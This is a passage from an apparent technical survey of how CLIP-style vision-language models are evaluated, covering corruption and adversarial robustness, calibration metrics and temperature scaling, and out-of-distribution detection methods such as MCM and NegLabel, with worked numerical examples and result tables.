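Shrinking alone need not cause mistakes, though, because halving every gap between class scores leaves their order unchanged, just as changing the temperature does. In these formulas, the shared pattern d shrinks both variances by the same factor, and only the noise n lowers their ratio (from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/7 in the example). The shared pattern can still cause errors by pulling all images toward whichever class descriptions it resembles. The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because rising severity would lower both variance and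 accuracy even if neither affected the other.

Bao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. Their method, Mint, adjusts the encoder's normalisation weights during testing to push apart the vectors of images that the model labels differently. On CIFAR-100-C, this increased the true between-class variance and raised accuracy from 35.8% to 44.1%. On ImageNet-C, it raised the accuracy of the ViT-L/14 above from 39.6% to 47.0%. However, Mint also moves the text vectors toward the average image vectors, which may account for some of the gain.

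### Fog and focus that follow depth

ImageNet-C's fog ignores how far away things are, whereas real fog hides a distant hill and spares the fence in front of it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which take the geometry of the scene into account. For fog, the new color of a pixel x is

I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

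Here R is the original color, A is the color of the fog, d is the distance to the camera, and β is the thickness of the fog. With β = 0.1 per meter, an object five meters away keeps 61% of its own color, and one thirty meters away keeps 5%.

To simulate focus blur, the program splits the scene into layers by depth and blurs each layer according to its distance from the part in focus. To simulate camera motion, it turns the photo into a 3D point cloud, renders the cloud from several positions along a path and combines the results, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones.

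ImageNet photos come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts it from a single image. On scenes with known depth, a model's errors under corruptions made with predicted depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors under corruptions made with true depth. That model estimated the orientation of surfaces, so the check is less informative about object recognition. Existing ImageNet classifiers showed general trends similar to those on ImageNet-C, though some methods that helped a lot there helped less on these corruptions.

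Tu and colleagues tested LAION-trained CLIP models on six of these corruptions: fog, near focus, far focus, flash and two kinds of motion blur. They plotted accuracy on corrupted images against accuracy on clean ones and fitted one line to convolutional encoders and another to transformers. The convolutional line was steeper, and more so at higher severities, so they concluded that convolutional encoders lose less accuracy when images are corrupted.

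When accuracy on corrupted images is plotted against clean accuracy, the size of the loss depends on the height of a line as well as its slope. A steeper line therefore means smaller losses only in the range where it lies above the shallower one. Suppose convolutional models with 60% and 70% clean accuracy score 20% and 32% in heavy fog, while transformers with the same clean accuracies score 30% and 38%. The convolutional line is steeper (1.2 against 0.8), but the convolutional models lose 40 and 38 points, while the transformers lose 30 and 32.

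A matched pair in Tu and colleagues' results suggests that architecture makes little difference. A ConvNeXt-Base and a ViT-B/16, both trained on LAION-2B, each average 64% over ImageNet and six shifted test sets. Under 3D corruption at severity 5, they score 35% and 34%. One pair isn't conclusive, but a large advantage for convolutional encoders should have been visible. SigLIP's usual lead over CLIP also disappears in one comparison. SigLIP ViT-L/16 beats CLIP ViT-L/14 in ordinary classification (75% to 72%), but both score 46% under severe 3D corruption.

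### Matching points across views

The evidence for convolutional encoders is stronger on a different task, correspondence matching. The evaluator picks a point in one image and finds the point in a second image with the most similar feature vector. The match is correct if it is within a set distance of the true point, and recall is the percentage of correct matches. The task doesn't use the text encoder, so it measures what the image encoder has retained about the location and identity of each part.

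Tu and colleagues used three datasets. ScanNet has views of indoor scenes and NAVI has views of single objects (their text swaps these two descriptions). In both, the two points are the same physical spot seen from different angles. In SPair-71K, the two points mark the same part on two different members of a class, such as the left paws of two dogs.

Convolutional CLIP encoders had higher recall than transformer ones on all three datasets, and their advantage grew as the viewpoints moved further apart. They matched DINOv2, the strongest model overall, on ScanNet. The transformer CLIP models also trailed a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so the architecture can't be the only reason for their weakness. Tu and colleagues suggest that architecture and training objective act together. Contrastive training scores only one vector for the whole image, so it does little to keep a transformer's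 vectors for individual patches distinct. A convolutional network builds its features from neighbouring pixels, which may preserve local detail anyway, but nobody tested this explanation directly.

Newer contrastive transformers have not closed the gap. *DINOv3* reports recall of 49.4% on NAVI and 42.6% on SPair for SigLIP 2, against 64.4% and 58.7% for DINOv3. PE Core, the most robust contrastive model in the corruption table above, reached only 39.9% and 23.1%. An encoder can evidently recognise objects well in corrupted images but match their parts poorly from one photo to another. These figures come from each encoder's last layer, so they don't rule out better spatial information in earlier layers.

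### Average case and worst case

The fog in ImageNet-C is the same whichever model is tested. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, are small changes chosen to make one particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich state the difference as an average against a minimum:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over changes δ of size below b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

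The budget b often limits how much any pixel may change, for example by 8 of 255 brightness levels. Nobody can check every permitted change, so evaluators run an automated search for changes that cause errors and count an image as correct only if the search finds none. The resulting figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a more thorough search might find more failures. Two such figures are comparable only if the budget and the search are the same. Evaluators often test only a sample of images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), for example, reports clean and worst-case accuracy on 13 datasets but limits the worst-case tests to 1,000 random images from each.

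Average-case accuracy is a very poor guide to worst-case accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested six zero-shot CLIP models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under three of the searches that had access to the model's weights, all six scored 0%, despite clean ImageNet accuracies of 60% to 71%. The matching ImageNet classifiers did slightly better, scoring at most 9.3%.

The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training the image encoder on images that contain such worst-case changes. TeCoA trains the encoder to match the altered image to the text of its correct class. FARE, the method behind Robust CLIP (2024), trains it to give the altered image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. FARE needs no labels, and it should preserve more accuracy on clean images because it keeps the new encoder's outputs close to the original's.

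*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP ViT-B/16 with several methods, including its own, TRAG. On clean ImageNet photos, the TeCoA version scored 58.6%, the FARE version 66.0% and the TRAG version 67.6%. On CIFAR-10, the three scored 74.7%, 84.8% and 89.2%, respectively.

The accuracy lost in fine-tuning can be estimated roughly. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the unmodified SigLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 68% in classification and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 59%. Wang and colleagues measured 66.9% for the same CLIP model on ImageNet alone, about eight points above its average. If the difference is similar for SigLIP, the original encoder would score about 76% on ImageNet, and fine-tuning would lower that by about 8 points with TRAG, 10 with FARE and 17 with TeCoA. A small loss doesn't prove that a defence is better,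 because an encoder that fine-tuning barely changed would keep its clean accuracy and remain just as easy to fool.

Some defences avoid this drawback by leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* checks at test time whether the model gives the same answer when an image is slightly changed, for example by flipping or blurring it. It reports better worst-case accuracy on 22 benchmarks with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new defences often fail quickly against new attacks, so this result needs retesting with attacks designed for this defence.

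## Calibration: does stated confidence match accuracy?

The tests so far count correct answers. Anyone who has to decide which answers to check by hand also needs to know how far to trust each one. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. The classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives 80% confidence, it labels 80% correctly, and likewise at every other level:

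P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Suppose a hospital sends a physician every scan that a model labels with less than 90% confidence. If the model is overconfident, many of its mistakes will never reach the physician.

### Expected calibration error

Few images get exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. With n images in total and nₘ in bin m, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

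ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m |

Here are ten invented predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Confidences (%) | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 54, 58, 62, 66 | the 58 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 75–100% | 81, 85, 89, 93, 95, 97 | the 81 and the 93 | 90% | 66.7% | 23.3 points |

The bins hold 40% and 60% of the predictions, so ECE = 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 23.3 = 20%.

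ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If the same ten predictions all go in one bin, their mean confidence is 78% and their accuracy is 70%, so ECE drops to 8%. It drops because the model's underconfidence on the first four images partly cancels its overconfidence on the other six. With a separate bin for each prediction, ECE rises to 38%, because each bin's accuracy can then only be 0% or 100%.

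Large test sets have the same problem in a milder form. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that wide bins bias ECE downward and bins with few images bias it upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 2 points in a bin of 400 images at 50% confidence, and about 0.9 points at 95%. The upward bias is therefore larger for less accurate models. In one family of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE than the others depending only on the number of bins.

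ECE can also be low for a model that is merely unsure. Take the earlier pair of models, each right on 70 of 100 images, add a third, and suppose the task has two classes:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every image | 29% | 1.39 |
| 70% on every image | 0% | 0.61 |
| 90% on half the images (45 of 50 right), 50% on the rest (25 of 50 right) | 0% | 0.51 |

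The second and third models both have a perfect ECE, but only the third helps a user find the doubtful images. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does distinguish them:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln( probability given to the true class of image i )

NLL needs no bins and heavily penalises confident mistakes. An example adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the true class a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. But NLL also falls when a model becomes more accurate, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. To account for accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted a line to NLL against classification error and compared how far each model lay from it. Effective robustness uses a similar comparison for accuracy.

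### Temperature scaling

Most miscalibration in neural networks is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. Temperature scaling corrects this with one number. If z is a model's list of class scores, the corrected probabilities are

softmax( z / T )

The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled images. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Applying T, like any change to the multiplier t, leaves accuracy unchanged.

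This T is separate from the temperature that CLIP learns in training. Training sets the multiplier t so that the model can pick the right caption out of 32,768, which doesn't guarantee suitable confidence when the choice is between three animals. Temperature scaling is applied after training and divides the scores by T. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 100 gave "dog" 95%. With T = 1.55, the effective multiplier is 64.5, and "dog" gets 86%.

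The value 1.55 comes from *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which found that the best T was about 1.55 for one CLIP model and 1.35 for another. For a given model, the best T stayed roughly the same across prompts and across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. A user could therefore fit T once on any labelled dataset and reuse it for new lists of classes, although fitting it on the target task still gave a lower ECE. A T fitted for one model may not suit another. In a small study of photographed postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that SigLIP remained comparatively miscalibrated at a temperature that suited CLIP-type models.

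A single temperature T cannot correct every pattern of miscalibration. In the ten predictions above, raising T would improve calibration in the overconfident bin but worsen it in the underconfident one.

Some papers use "calibration" to mean something else. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, shift CLIP's scores away from classes that it predicts too often. They report a 4.13-point gain in accuracy but don't report calibration error, so their results don't show whether the model's confidence became more reliable.

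### Is zero-shot CLIP well calibrated?

Minderer and colleagues concluded that CLIP is "well-calibrated given its accuracy", though unlike the other models they compared, it was never trained on ImageNet's labels. But they tested only two CLIP models, OpenAI's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

Tu and colleagues tested many more models and found that the conclusion holds mainly for those trained on OpenAI's WIT data. Models trained on LAION-80M were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Among LAION models of similar accuracy, calibration varied with the training subset. This differs from their result for visual factors, where models trained on all the LAION subsets fell on one line.

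*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) provides an independent check by comparing LAION-trained CLIP models with classifiers of the same type trained on class labels.

| Encoder | Training | ECE on ImageNet (%) | ECE on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Class labels | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Base | CLIP, LAION-400M | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Class labels | 2.5 | 2.8 |
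| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP, LAION-400M | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| ViT-Large | Class labels | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| ViT-Large | CLIP, LAION-2B | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Class labels | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | CLIP, LAION-2B | 1.7 | 8.0 |

Vishniakov and colleagues describe CLIP models as overconfident, which fits the smaller ones. The larger ones are better calibrated on ImageNet than the classifiers trained on labels, but much worse on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. The larger models have bigger encoders and more training data, so the table can't show which of the two improved their calibration.

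The training source seems to matter a great deal. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 2.0% on ImageNet and 3.5% on ImageNet-R for a CLIP ViT-B/16 that appears to be OpenAI's. The LAION-400M model in the table has the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (67.0% against 66.7%), but its ECEs are 7.3% and 13.3%. The two studies may have used different prompts and bins, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly ten points on ImageNet-R. Only some released CLIP models, therefore, are well calibrated.

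Temperature scaling changes the comparison. Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on half of ImageNet's validation images, then tested on the other half and on the shifted sets. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models had lower ECE and NLL than other models of similar accuracy, including CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The LAION models' poor calibration was thus largely an error in overall confidence, which a single value of T can correct.

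The temperature fitted on ImageNet also reduced calibration error on the shifted images of ImageNet-A for CLIP models, but not clearly for others. However, ImageNet-A is an especially unfavourable test for ImageNet classifiers, because its makers selected photos that people recognise but that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet performed poorly on. ImageNet classifiers were also trained on images much like those used to fit the temperature, so their fitted temperature may reflect an unusually easy case. For CLIP, ImageNet is closer to being just another dataset.

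*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) provides better evidence that the correction transfers. In its tests of 35 models, temperature scaling significantly reduced ECE even when the classes used to fit T differed from the test classes.

### Overconfidence after test-time adaptation

People often adapt CLIP to a task or to the test images. Most methods for doing this improve its accuracy but worsen its zero-shot calibration, according to the review of earlier work in *SoC* (2026).

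Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) shows why. It adjusts the prompt for each test image without using labels. The method makes many altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions for them, and takes one training step that changes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, so lowering it directly rewards confidence. The method has no label to check whether the confident answer is right. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) adds that altered copies of the image dominate the update, and nothing ties the result to the model's prediction for the original image.

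Jiang and colleagues isolated this effect by examining only images whose predicted label stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on these images cannot change, even if confidence does. On ImageNet-A, TPT kept the same label for 83% of images, and on these its confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. DPE, a method that adjusts the vectors representing each class, kept the same label for 61% of images, and on these its confidence rose by 29.5 points and ECE by 19.2.

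Their remedy, Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC), uses the unadapted model as a reference:

1. Run the original model on the image and compute the entropy of its probabilities.
2. Run the adapted model on the same image and compute the entropy again.
3. If the entropy has not fallen, keep the adapted prediction as it is.
4. If it has fallen, divide the adapted scores by the smallest T that brings the entropy back to its original value.

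Suppose the original model gives dog, wolf and cat 70%, 20% and 10%, and the adapted model gives them 90%, 7% and 3%. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.39. Setting T to about 1.87 brings it back to 0.80 and changes the probabilities to 71%, 18% and 11%. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, ZAEC needs no labels and finds a new T for each image. It never changes the order of the classes, so it keeps the accuracy gained from adaptation.

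Jiang and colleagues tested it on TPT, DPE and three other methods. TPS shifts the class vectors, TDA stores features of earlier test images, and DLAE adjusts the class scores. These are averages over four shifted versions of ImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, ordinary temperature scaling | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
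| TPT | 59.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TPS | 63.2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| TDA | 58.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | 63.9 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| DLAE | 64.1 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

ZAEC removes most of the added calibration error, though all five methods remain slightly worse calibrated than the original model. A further experiment supports the claim that sharpening causes this error. Across ImageNet and its four variants, correcting only the predictions whose entropy had fallen cut TPT's ECE from 11.6% to 5.2%, while correcting only those whose entropy had risen left it almost unchanged at 11.8%. NLL, which doesn't use bins, also fell in the first case, from 1.67 to 1.60, so the improvement isn't just a result of how ECE bins predictions.

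The method assumes that the original model's uncertainty was about right, which is sometimes false. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, zero-shot CLIP was underconfident, with an ECE of 5.1%. DPE raised its confidence and reduced ECE to 1.7%, but ZAEC then undid this improvement and raised ECE to 5.4%. If the original model is overconfident, as with a model trained on LAION-80M, the method could instead make the adapted model overconfident. Jiang and colleagues tested only a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50.

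Other remedies change the tuning itself. Several add a penalty that constrains the model's outputs, but *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these penalties often reduce accuracy. It instead starts from a prompt for which small changes barely affect the loss, and reports that this improves accuracy and calibration without extra work at test time. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) adapts temperature scaling to prompt tuning, but requires more computation.

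Whether adaptation is worthwhile without a correction depends on how people use the confidence. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers when users can set aside the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. In one pair, one model was 8 points more accurate and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than 70% of the images. In another pair, one model was 3 points more accurate and the other had an ECE 3 points lower, and the more accurate model was still better in most practical settings.

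But this comparison fixes the share of images to set aside, so it depends on how a model ranks images by confidence, not on the confidence values. The values matter when a hospital refers every scan below 90% confidence to a physician, because a wrong answer that adaptation raises from 75% to 95% would no longer be referred.

### Prompt tuning and unfamiliar classes

CoOp and similar methods learn a prompt in advance from a few labelled images per class. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad et al., 2026) split the classes of 11 datasets into base classes for tuning and novel classes reserved for testing. With 16 images per base class, CoOp raised ECE from 3.6% to 6.4% on base classes and from 4.4% to 12.5% on novel ones. *M-PFT* (2026) reports a similar 12.6% for CoOp on novel classes.

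The two increases have opposite causes. On base classes, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.0% but confidence did not rise as much, so the model became underconfident. On novel classes, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3% while the gap between the top two scores grew, which made the model overconfident. The same learned prompt is used with every class name, but it was tuned only on the base classes. The idea that adaptation raises confidence faster than accuracy therefore fits the results for novel classes but not for base classes.

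Sharifdeen and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. One encourages a large, consistent gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The other keeps the mean and spread of the class descriptions' embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. With both terms, CoOp's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9% on base classes and 4.8% on novel ones.

Ordinary temperature scaling did almost as well on base classes (3.0% ECE) but left an ECE of 9.5% on novel ones. However, this comparison is flawed because the temperature-scaled model has a base accuracy of 83.1%, against 81.0% for plain CoOp. Dividing scores by T cannot change accuracy, so the two results must come from different training runs, which may also explain part of the difference in ECE.

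### What an average over datasets hides

CoOp's average ECE of 6.4% on base classes is not typical of the 11 datasets. ECE on Aircraft, which contains photos of aircraft models, rose from 3.0% to 25.7%, and this accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the average. CoOp improved calibration on Caltech101, pets and satellite images. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on 11 datasets, TPS had an average ECE of 24.3%, with values ranging from 5.8% on Caltech101 to 49.0% on satellite images. An average over datasets also gives each one the same weight, however many images or classes it has.

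Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. CoOp's accuracy on the base classes of Aircraft was 35.2%. At that accuracy, an ECE of 25.7% could mean an average confidence of about 61% if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin, or about 10% if it is underconfident in every bin. The overconfident model would give many wrong predictions too much confidence, while the underconfident one would cause nearly every image to be sent for review.

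Pooling images from different groups can completely hide calibration errors. Suppose a tuned model gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of images from base and novel classes, and is right on 90% of the base-class images and 70% of the novel-class images. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each group, but both are 80% when the groups are combined, so the measured error is zero. The same can happen with two dog breeds in one dataset. Class-wise ECE reduces this risk by measuring each class separately before averaging, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the estimate for any one class is very noisy.

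## Detecting images that belong to none of the listed classes

Calibration only makes sense when the correct class is on the list. When the dog, wolf and cat classifier receives the teapot, every answer is wrong, and the user needs the classifier to decline. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection gives each image a score, labels the images that score above a threshold, and declines to label the rest. Below, we call an image "familiar" if its class is on the list and "unfamiliar" otherwise.

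### Outside the list, not outside the training data

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the listed classes, even if the model trained on similar images. This distinction hardly matters for a classifier trained only on ImageNet's labels, because its listed classes are its training classes, but it matters a lot for CLIP. CLIP has almost certainly trained on photos of teapots, yet a photo of a teapot is unfamiliar if the user lists only three other classes. Adding "teapot" to the list makes the same photo familiar without changing the model's weights.

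A low score therefore means that the listed prompts fit the image poorly, or that none fits much better than the others. It doesn't mean that the image is new to the model. An image of a listed class can also score low if CLIP has learned little about what things with that name look like.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Two metrics measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

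Here are invented scores for 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images:

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 |

The 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images make 200 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The familiar image scores higher in 150 + 32 + 5 = 187 of them, so AUROC is 93.5%. A threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images and 2 of the 10 unfamiliar ones, so FPR@95 is 20%.

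If the four familiar images that scored 0.6 had scored 0.4 instead, AUROC would fall only to 87.5%, but FPR@95 would rise to 50%, because it depends on the lowest-scoring familiar images.

Neither number measures how many of the rejected images are unfamiliar. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and FPR@95 is 25%, the system rejects 75 of them along with 495 familiar images, so only 13% of its rejections are correct. Setting the threshold requires a sample of familiar images, even when the method needs no training.

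### Maximum concept matching

The simplest score for a contrastive model is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced. With sᵢ for the cosine between the image and the prompt for class i,

MCM = maxᵢ [ exp(t·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·sⱼ) ]

This is the confidence from ordinary zero-shot classification, except that Ming and colleagues set the multiplier t to 1, not 100. The choice of t can change which of two images scores higher. Take a husky, which looks like both a dog and a wolf, and a teapot (invented cosines):

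| Image | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Score at t = 100 | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.731 | 0.3422 |
| Teapot | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.936 | 0.3412 |

At t = 100 the teapot scores higher, because the husky's probability is split between two classes. At t = 1 the husky scores higher. The difference is tiny, but only the order matters for detection. For small t·s and K classes, the score at t = 1 is approximately

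(1/K) · (1 + largest cosine − average cosine)

So MCM at this setting measures how much the best match exceeds the average match. Ming and colleagues chose it because unfamiliar images tend to have nearly equal cosines with all the listed prompts. They prove that, under an assumption of this kind, thresholding the softmax score at a high enough temperature accepts no more unfamiliar images than thresholding the largest cosine alone.

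With ten ImageNet classes on the list, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR@95 of 0.3% across four collections of unfamiliar images: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). With 100 classes, the figures were 94.5% and 32.6%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.8% and 43.9% for the full list of 1,000.

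The variety of the listed classes probably contributes to this decline, along with the length of the list. In tests by Ming and colleagues, a list of 101 foods gave an AUROC of 99.4% and a list of 200 bird species gave 98.7%, both well above the 94.5% for 100 assorted ImageNet classes. When a list is varied, some prompt on it is likely to fit almost any photo, which probably makes detection harder.

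### NegLabel: adding words that should not fit

MCM compares an image only with the names of the listed classes, although a contrastive model can compare it with any word. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which adds thousands of words unrelated to the listed classes and checks whether the image matches those words better than the class names.

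1. Collect nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database.
2. Compute the cosine between each word's text vector and that of every listed class.
3. Rate each word by its similarity to one of the closer classes, at the 5th percentile of distance. With 1,000 classes, this is roughly the 50th closest.
4. Keep the 10,000 words with the lowest similarity.

The score is the listed classes' share of the total:

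NegLabel = Σ_listed exp(t·sᵢ) / ( Σ_listed exp(t·sᵢ) + Σ_added exp(t·sⱼ) )

Suppose the added words are "crockery" and "granite", with cosines of 0.28 and 0.15 for the teapot and 0.16 and 0.17 for the husky. At t = 100, the husky scores above 0.999 and the teapot scores 0.0004. The husky's resemblance to a wolf no longer lowers its score, because the formula adds up the terms for all the listed classes instead of taking only the largest.

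Jiang and colleagues explain why adding words helps by treating each word as a yes-or-no test. Suppose a familiar image has a 1% chance of matching any given added word, and an unfamiliar image has a 2% chance. With 100 words, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the match counts of the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the counts barely overlap. But this calculation assumes matches are independent. An image that matches "crockery" will probably match "tableware" too, so the real gain from adding words must be smaller.

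Adding more words also produces more accidental matches with familiar images. NegLabel therefore splits the added words into groups, computes a score with each group and averages the scores, which limits the effect of any one poorly chosen word.

### Removing the bias in the added words

Some of the 10,000 words may fit listed classes after all. Step 3 even makes this likely for a long list, since a word can be close to a few dozen of the 1,000 classes and still get a low similarity rating. Peng and colleagues correct for such words statistically, without trying to identify them. They treat the word list as a mixture in which a share π of the words relate to the listed classes. If A(·) is the average of exp(t·s) over a group of words, then

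A(unrelated words) = [ A(all words) − π · A(related words) ] / (1 − π)

For example, if the average is 10 over all words and 14 over related ones, and π is 0.5, the average over unrelated words is (10 − 0.5 × 14) / 0.5 = 6. This average, multiplied by a constant, replaces the sum over added words in NegLabel's score.

Peng and colleagues estimate the first average from 12,000 typical WordNet words. For the second, they create artificial related words by adding slight random noise to the text vectors of the listed classes. They set π to 0.5 by hand because measuring it would require labelled data. The formula can give a negative estimate, so the score can't be read as a probability.

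With a CLIP ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, the correction raised average AUROC from 94.77% to 95.01% and cut FPR@95 from 23.80% to 21.59%. The second change is the more useful one, since it means about 22 fewer unfamiliar images accepted per thousand. The results for ViT-B/16 are similar, and they also show how much depends on the choice of words. The middle columns give AUROC, and all figures are percentages:

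| Method and word list | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no added words | 94.6 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 90.8 | 43.9 |
| NegLabel, WordNet | 99.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 25.4 |
| Debiased, WordNet | 99.5 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 94.5 | 22.4 |
| NegLabel, common words | 86.9 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 48.1 |
| Debiased, common words | 88.9 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 42.8 |

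When NegLabel uses a list of common English words instead of WordNet, it does worse on average than MCM, which uses no added words. Nearly all of the loss is on iNaturalist and Textures, while the results for scenes hardly change. This is probably because WordNet contains many names of species and a list of common words doesn't. NegLabel works well when its vocabulary happens to cover the unfamiliar images, so its near-perfect score on iNaturalist may not carry over to images that WordNet describes poorly. The choice of word list changes AUROC by 4.9 points, compared with 0.3 for the correction for bias.

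NegLabel has a clearer advantage when the familiar images look unusual. With the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R as the familiar set, Peng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.7% for MCM and 94.5% for NegLabel. With the difficult photos of ImageNet-A, the figures were 72.2% and 87.9%. A cartoon dog fits the label "dog" less well than a photo does, which lowers its MCM score. But it still fits "dog" much better than an unrelated label such as "granite", so its NegLabel score stays high.

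Other methods use a language model to propose the added labels. *NegAS* (2026) does this for object detection, and again keeps the proposals least similar to the listed classes. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes images as well as text. For images very different from the listed classes, its pipeline drafts a label, generates a picture of it, and feeds the picture to the model to get a better label. Its AUROC averaged 99.56% over lists of birds, cars, foods and pets. But MaxLogit, which takes the largest class score before any softmax and needs no added labels, averaged 99.54%, so these tests are too easy to show whether the extra steps help.

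MaxLogit also beat MCM on all four lists (MCM averaged 98.64%), even though MCM's softmax was expected to help. This may be because the lists are narrow. A photo of a sparrow fits all 200 bird prompts fairly well, so its best match doesn't score far above the average.

### Faults in the test sets

The datasets that usually supply the unfamiliar images were collected for other purposes, and some of their images contain objects from ImageNet's list. For example, a kitchen scene in Places may well include a refrigerator. If the detector accepts the photo because of the refrigerator, it is arguably right, but the test counts this as an error.

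Even a few images of listed classes in an unfamiliar set limit the best possible score. Suppose 10% of the set actually shows listed classes, and a perfect detector can't tell these images from other familiar ones. Its AUROC would then be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, and its FPR@95 would be 9.5%. The leading methods in the table above differ by much less than this, so their order could depend on these mislabeled images.

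NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by taking images from existing sets and removing those that show listed classes. Tu and colleagues added it to their evaluation for this reason, and their main conclusions from the older sets also held on NINCO.

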